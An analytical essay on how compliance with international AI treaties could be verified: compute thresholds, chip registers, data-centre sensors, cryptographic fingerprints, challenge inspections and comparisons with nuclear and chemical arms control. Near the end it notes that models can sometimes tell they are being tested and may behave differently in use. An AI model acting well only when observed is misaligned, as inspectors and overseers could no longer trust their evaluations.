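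This objection is weaker against agreement on practice than against agreement on principle. A rule that limits a drone to two hours and ten square kilometres would be an incompletely theorised agreement in Sunstein's sense. One general might accept it out of respect for civilians and another to avoid losing an expensive drone. In most of the AI texts so far, states have instead agreed on the abstract words and left the particulars open.

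Defenders of vague texts reply that governments can make them precise later, and this has happened. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI, and the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed a version of them within weeks. In 2023 the OECD made its definition of an AI system more precise, and the next year the EU put nearly the same definition into its AI Act, which provides for fines on companies that break its rules. In 1995 judges likewise supplied the definition missing from Common Article 3.

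The autonomous weapons talks are a less encouraging case. The eleven principles of 2019 grew into several pages of fairly specific measures by December 2025. Once those measures looked like the basis for a treaty, the states that had tolerated them as non-binding began to cut them back. Vague rules later became precise in the EU and at the Yugoslavia tribunal because legislators or judges could add detail without asking every government that had agreed to them. No AI forum has a body with that power. Even if states agreed on precise limits, they would need a way to check whether others kept them. The CCW's parties are due to decide in 2028 whether the new instrument will be binding, and the decision will need the consent of all 128, including Russia and the United States.

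## Studies of whether AI agreements could be verified

Rival governments are unlikely to accept strict limits on AI if they cannot check each other's compliance. No AI agreement has inspectors yet, so the research on verification consists of designs, laboratory measurements and comparisons with older treaties. This research can show that a method is possible or reveal a flaw in it, but not whether governments would let inspectors use the method or how long it would work against a state determined to cheat.

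Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is one of the earlier comparisons of nuclear and AI verification. Baker expected many of the difficulties of nuclear arms control to recur with AI, including protecting secrets and counting dual-use equipment across a whole country. The main difference Baker saw was that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority and so would accept less inspection, though this might change as the risks grew.

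Nearly all later proposals start from computer chips. Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, or operations, on specialised chips. It also takes data and algorithms, but people can copy those unnoticed, whereas chips are physical objects that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks in chip production: the Dutch firm ASML makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

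### Definitions, thresholds and declarations

An AI version of the chemical treaty's general purpose criterion would forbid training or using a model for harmful purposes. The criterion's test of whether quantities fit a permitted purpose would help little with AI. An ink maker with sixty times the solvent it needs would look suspicious, but a company with 100,000 AI chips could use all of them to train either a medical model or a model that writes cyberattacks. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, leaves out agreements that concern only intentions, because inspectors cannot observe intentions.

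Inspectors could instead test what a finished model can do, such as whether it gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. Such tests exist, but they find only the dangers someone thought to test for. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) therefore prefer a limit on the computation used in training, which regulators can measure before the model exists.

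A computation threshold is the nearest counterpart to the chemical treaty's schedules, and the EU's AI Act already contains one. It is cruder because a harmless model can exceed the threshold and a dangerous one can stay under it. Companies also design around fixed limits. Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia built several new chips for the Chinese market after the United States restricted chip exports to China. When chemists design around the schedules, the treaty's general purpose criterion still applies, but AI has no equally workable definition.

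Each state would declare its large data centres, the chips in them and its biggest training runs. Much of this information already exists. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud companies record for commercial reasons which chips a customer rents and for how long, along with power use and network traffic. But they keep these records for their own use, and no treaty requires them to share the data with foreign inspectors. Chips are easier to track than chemicals because only a few factories make them. If inspectors know how many chips exist, each one they account for is one fewer that could be in a secret project.

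### Inspecting a data centre without taking its secrets

A chemical inspector can take a sample to find out what a plant makes, but an inspector in a data centre can count the chips and still not be able to tell by looking whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods, or "layers", for addressing this problem, based on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts.

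| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | The chip keeps a record of what it runs | States may not trust the chip's maker, and older chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides check the data passing between chips against the declaration | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work adds up to the total | Several technical problems are unsolved |
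| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Cheats may need few accomplices and choose loyal ones |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff can lie |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other | Others cannot easily check an agency's claims |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that AI agreements could be verified, since they came up with both the difficulties and the answers. They also think that cheats could probably get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, but that inspectors and others could start using the methods that rely on people soon.

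Harack and colleagues are less confident in whistleblowers. They expect whistleblowing to work in open fields such as academic research but not in military projects, where a government can pick loyal staff and threaten the families of the rest. The Soviet biological weapons programme is evidence for both views, since a defector exposed it, but only after well over a decade.

Combining verification methods makes cheating easier to detect. If a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one method and a 5% chance of getting past another, the chance of getting past both is 1%, but only if the two are independent. They may not be, because a government that controls the building could defeat both in the same way.

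Researchers have begun to test the sensors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false. If the software were wrong 5% of the time in both directions, and ten of the thousand jobs in a data centre were secret training, inspectors would get about fifty false alarms along with nine or ten real ones. Harack and colleagues also warn that classifying jobs reliably is very hard even when nobody is hiding anything.

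Later work deals with deliberate hiding. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from sensors on the power supply of one type of Nvidia chip, including recordings of training concealed within work declared as serving users. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also relies on physical signals. With an outside meter, inspectors do not have to trust the chip's own software, but a method that works on one chip may not work on 100,000 chips doing many things at once.

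Inspectors could also check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would keep the data, the code and regular snapshots of the unfinished model. Inspectors would pick stretches of the run at random, rerun the training from one snapshot and check whether the result matches the next. Chips do not always give exactly the same result twice, so the comparison needs a margin for error.

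All this requires looking at things that companies and armies guard closely. Covering up the secrets, as managed access allows at a chemical site, would not work here, because the code, data and model are both the evidence and the secret. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that computers do the looking, in four steps:

1. Equipment in the inspected data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for the data it handles. This is a short string that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the data from it, and nobody can swap in other data later without a mismatch.
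2. At an agreed time, the inspected state brings the real data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and both monitor.
3. Computers there compare the data with the fingerprints and run the other side's tests, for example for forbidden training data.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the fingerprints. Special network hardware could also produce them, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might need only months to design and install it, compared with years for new chip features. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has since presented a schematic design for such a device.

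The neutral data centre is the weakest part of the plan. It would hold secrets from both sides, which makes it a very attractive target for spies, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge security problems that have no publicly known solution. Each side might insist on the right to erase everything in it without asking the other. The inspecting state also wants to keep its tests secret so that nobody can prepare a model to pass them, while the inspected state wants proof that the tests aren't being used to steal its data. If software could not settle a dispute, human assessors might have to see the material and, in an extreme case, live for years at a sealed site. Harack and colleagues think this extreme version would be unworkable in most situations.

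Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that states can often make up for missing verification technology by giving inspectors more physical access. But physical access is what governments have been most reluctant to grant, as the chemical weapons negotiators found.

### Data centres that nobody declared

The chemical treaty relies on challenge inspection to find undeclared factories. An AI treaty could easily include a similar right to inspect, and six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare do. But a state needs to know where to send the inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals contain more measures for controlling known data centres than for finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls.

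Satellites can reportedly spot data centres reliably, mainly by their cooling equipment, if they use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. The research group Epoch AI has used public sources to locate data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Some of the remaining 4.5 million or so have unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could surely find more.

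*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to find secret training or data centres, and how a state might evade them, such as by building underground, releasing the heat into a lake, putting the computers inside a power station or buying chips through shell companies. Customs records, bank reports and informants would catch some of this. Informants have a good record in the nuclear field. In one of the paper's case studies, an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations.

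### One training run, from declaration to suspicion

A hypothetical treaty shows how these methods would fit together. It requires states to declare any training run of more than 10^26 operations before the run starts. A company has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical speed. It wants to train a model on half of them for 70 days. That would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so its state must declare the run.

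The government sends the inspectorate the training run's location, dates and number of chips, along with a fingerprint of the training plan, which itself stays secret. Inspectors visit, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a register. After the run, they repeat 50 of its 1,000 recorded segments, which takes 5% of the original computation. If the company falsified 50 segments, the inspectors have about a 93% chance of repeating at least one of them.

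The other half of the chips, which the company says serve customers, is harder to check. The whole site can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, so a secret run that just reaches the threshold would need only 8% of its capacity. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of the site's possible work, and a power meter with a 10% error would not be accurate enough. The company could also split a secret run into a thousand small jobs, each far below the threshold. Harack and colleagues suggest checking small jobs at random, because a large violation would have to pass many checks.

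Suppose a rival government notices that importers have bought 10,000 chips that are missing from the register, and that an industrial building has a new cooling system. It demands a challenge inspection. Under the chemical treaty's timetable, the host could take up to 120 hours to open the building if it had secrets to protect. That would give staff time to copy the model onto portable drives and erase the machines. Unlike mustard gas, the erased model might leave no traces for inspectors to find. But the chips and the cooling plant would be hard to move unseen, and their presence would prove a breach if the AI treaty also required states to register chips. A rule about chips is therefore easier to enforce at short notice than a rule about what the chips have computed.

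The inspectors' chances also depend on the threshold. The table assumes a secret run of exactly the threshold size and one kilowatt per chip.

| Threshold (operations) | Time on 10,000 hidden chips | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 289 days | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 2,900 | 2.9 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 3 days | 290 | 0.3 megawatts |

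A violator rushing to complete 10^26 operations would need a site large enough that satellites should detect it. For 10^25 operations, the site would draw well under 10 megawatts, the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Newer chips do more computation with the same power, which makes hiding even easier.

### Which agreements the Oxford group thinks states could check

Harack and colleagues based their conclusions on published research and informal discussions among specialists in several fields, including cryptography and international relations. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, algorithms improve fast, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier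 ones.

| Agreement | Could states check it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Pool resources in a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI in weapons | Very limited | Limited |

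They estimate that a crash programme could make a few important data centres checkable in about a year, and that a sturdier system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense work. The estimate assumes that governments want the system and will let foreigners inspect their hardware. It also depends on the neutral data centre, and the report leaves open whether that is feasible, so the "yes" for data centres is best read as conditional.

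Weapons are harder to verify, and more engineering would only partly solve the problem. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so armies will not want inspectors near it. Weapons also move around, and their software can change quickly enough that a drone inspected in the morning could be running a different program by the afternoon.

Harack and colleagues consider several ways around this. A state could show that the AI in a weapon has no physical means of firing it, or seal an approved program into the device. The least speculative idea is for weapons to log what they do and for the state to publish only digital fingerprints of the logs. Neutral reviewers would see the logs themselves later, perhaps years after the war, but they would still learn about the army's operations. If the UN talks on autonomous weapons produce binding limits on how long or over what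 area a drone may search for targets, other states would have to check compliance largely through wreckage, witnesses and intelligence, as they do for most of the Geneva rules.

### What past inspection systems suggest

Wasil and colleagues studied five arrangements for dual-use technology: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the American–Russian START treaties on nuclear weapons, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. For each, they examined its purpose, its powers, who governs it and what happened when a state broke the rules. They concluded that agreements need strong verification, extra influence for technically advanced states and benefits for members. The IAEA, for example, reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the chemical treaty's council has a similar arrangement.

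Five cases chosen by the researchers cannot show how often such features succeed, but the START case shows that verification can work for years between rivals and then stop over a dispute unrelated to warhead numbers. The original treaty let each side keep inspectors permanently at some of the other's sites. Under its successor, New START, Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and then suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but neither could fully check that the other did.

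The two-day research event in April 2026 at which Wan and colleagues counted arms control agreements also produced a larger comparison. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They distinguished inspectors sent by the other party from inspectors who work for an international institution.

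In treaties between two states, 4.9% of the mechanisms used institutional inspectors, compared with 47.4% in treaties among many states. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often. All ten promises not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-party treaties.

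Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty among many states needs its own inspectorate and a promise not to obstruct surveillance. Their reasoning is sensible, since hundreds of pairs of states cannot easily inspect each other, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. But their data support the conclusion less firmly than they suggest, because slightly more than half of the mechanisms in treaties among many states had no institutional inspectors, and one treaty can supply several of the 99 mechanisms. If the first serious AI agreement is between the United States and China, the same data favour having the two inspect each other. American inspectors did this for thirteen years at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, watching every truck that left the gate.

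The paper's most original proposal concerns challenge inspections, which no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ever requested by mid-2025. A monitoring network would track electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and an unexplained anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection. Because no government would have to accuse another, this would avoid much of the diplomatic damage of a first request, and a false alarm would not embarrass any one government.

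Automatic triggers would also create disputes, because states would have to agree in advance on what counts as an anomaly, and each would push for a definition that spared its own data centres. A trigger sensitive enough to catch a small hidden site would also send inspectors to new aluminium smelters. Triggers would not help with enforcement either, which is where the response to Syria's gas attacks fell short.

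### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that dual use is harder to handle in AI than in chemical weapons control, because sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Phosgene is a closer parallel because it does have civilian uses, but inspectors at a phosgene plant can compare what goes in with what comes out, and a data centre has no output they can weigh. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also treats computing power as much more dual-use than nuclear material or machines that make DNA. The usual reply is to regulate the size of a training run and test the resulting model instead of trying to sort chips into peaceful and harmful ones.

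Models can also be copied. A state that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy, whereas nerve gas burned in front of them is gone. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that nobody copied data, so they would concentrate on how developers create models, which takes far more computation than copying them. Serving a powerful model to millions of users also takes many chips, so a stolen copy is less useful without a large data centre. This argument is weaker for small models and for harmful uses that need only a few copies.

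Computation thresholds for AI models go out of date much faster than lists of controlled chemicals. The OPCW first changed its schedules after 22 years, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that new AI abilities appear every 6 to 24 months. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering dangerous models. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier results with fewer operations. The European Commission can already change the EU's thresholds without a full vote of the European Parliament, but states have rarely given an international body such a power.

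A falling threshold also leaves countries less time to detect and answer violations, and restraint depends on their ability to do so quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused their most advanced AI work. The agreement holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. If the supply of chips keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one numerical example, the agreement holds until month 18.9. That figure depends on the assumed numbers, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a pause would need either inspections that get faster every year or a cap on new chips.

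Rules about chips do not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how governments could check compliance with limits on research itself. This would probably be the most intrusive kind of verification, because a few people with ordinary computers can carry out a research project, and its product is an idea.

Inspectors would also be scarce. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. More automatic monitoring would require fewer people, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that specialists might prefer an institution that also does inspiring research to one that only polices others. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, so a model that behaves well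 in front of an inspector may behave differently in use.

### Starting with what is easy to check

Several of these researchers think governments should begin with rules they can already verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with very strict limits. It proposes reaching those limits in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency, as arms control agreements have often done.

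Harack and colleagues describe how states could begin verification cautiously. A state could deposit an encrypted list of its sensitive sites and reveal parts of it later, when challenged. It could exempt a few military data centres at first and reduce the exemptions over time. Inspectors could check computations months after the event, and the delay could shrink as trust grew. Governments could also prepare on their own, for instance by not building AI data centres next to weapons factories, so that a later inspection would expose fewer secrets.

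The danger is that governments stop after the easy agreements. States can already verify joint projects, but these do little to restrain anyone who stays outside, and governments have readily signed AI summit texts that require little of them. Easy rules are more useful if later rules depend on them, as with a register of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if states tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Until tracking starts, each year's production adds to the chips they would have to find.
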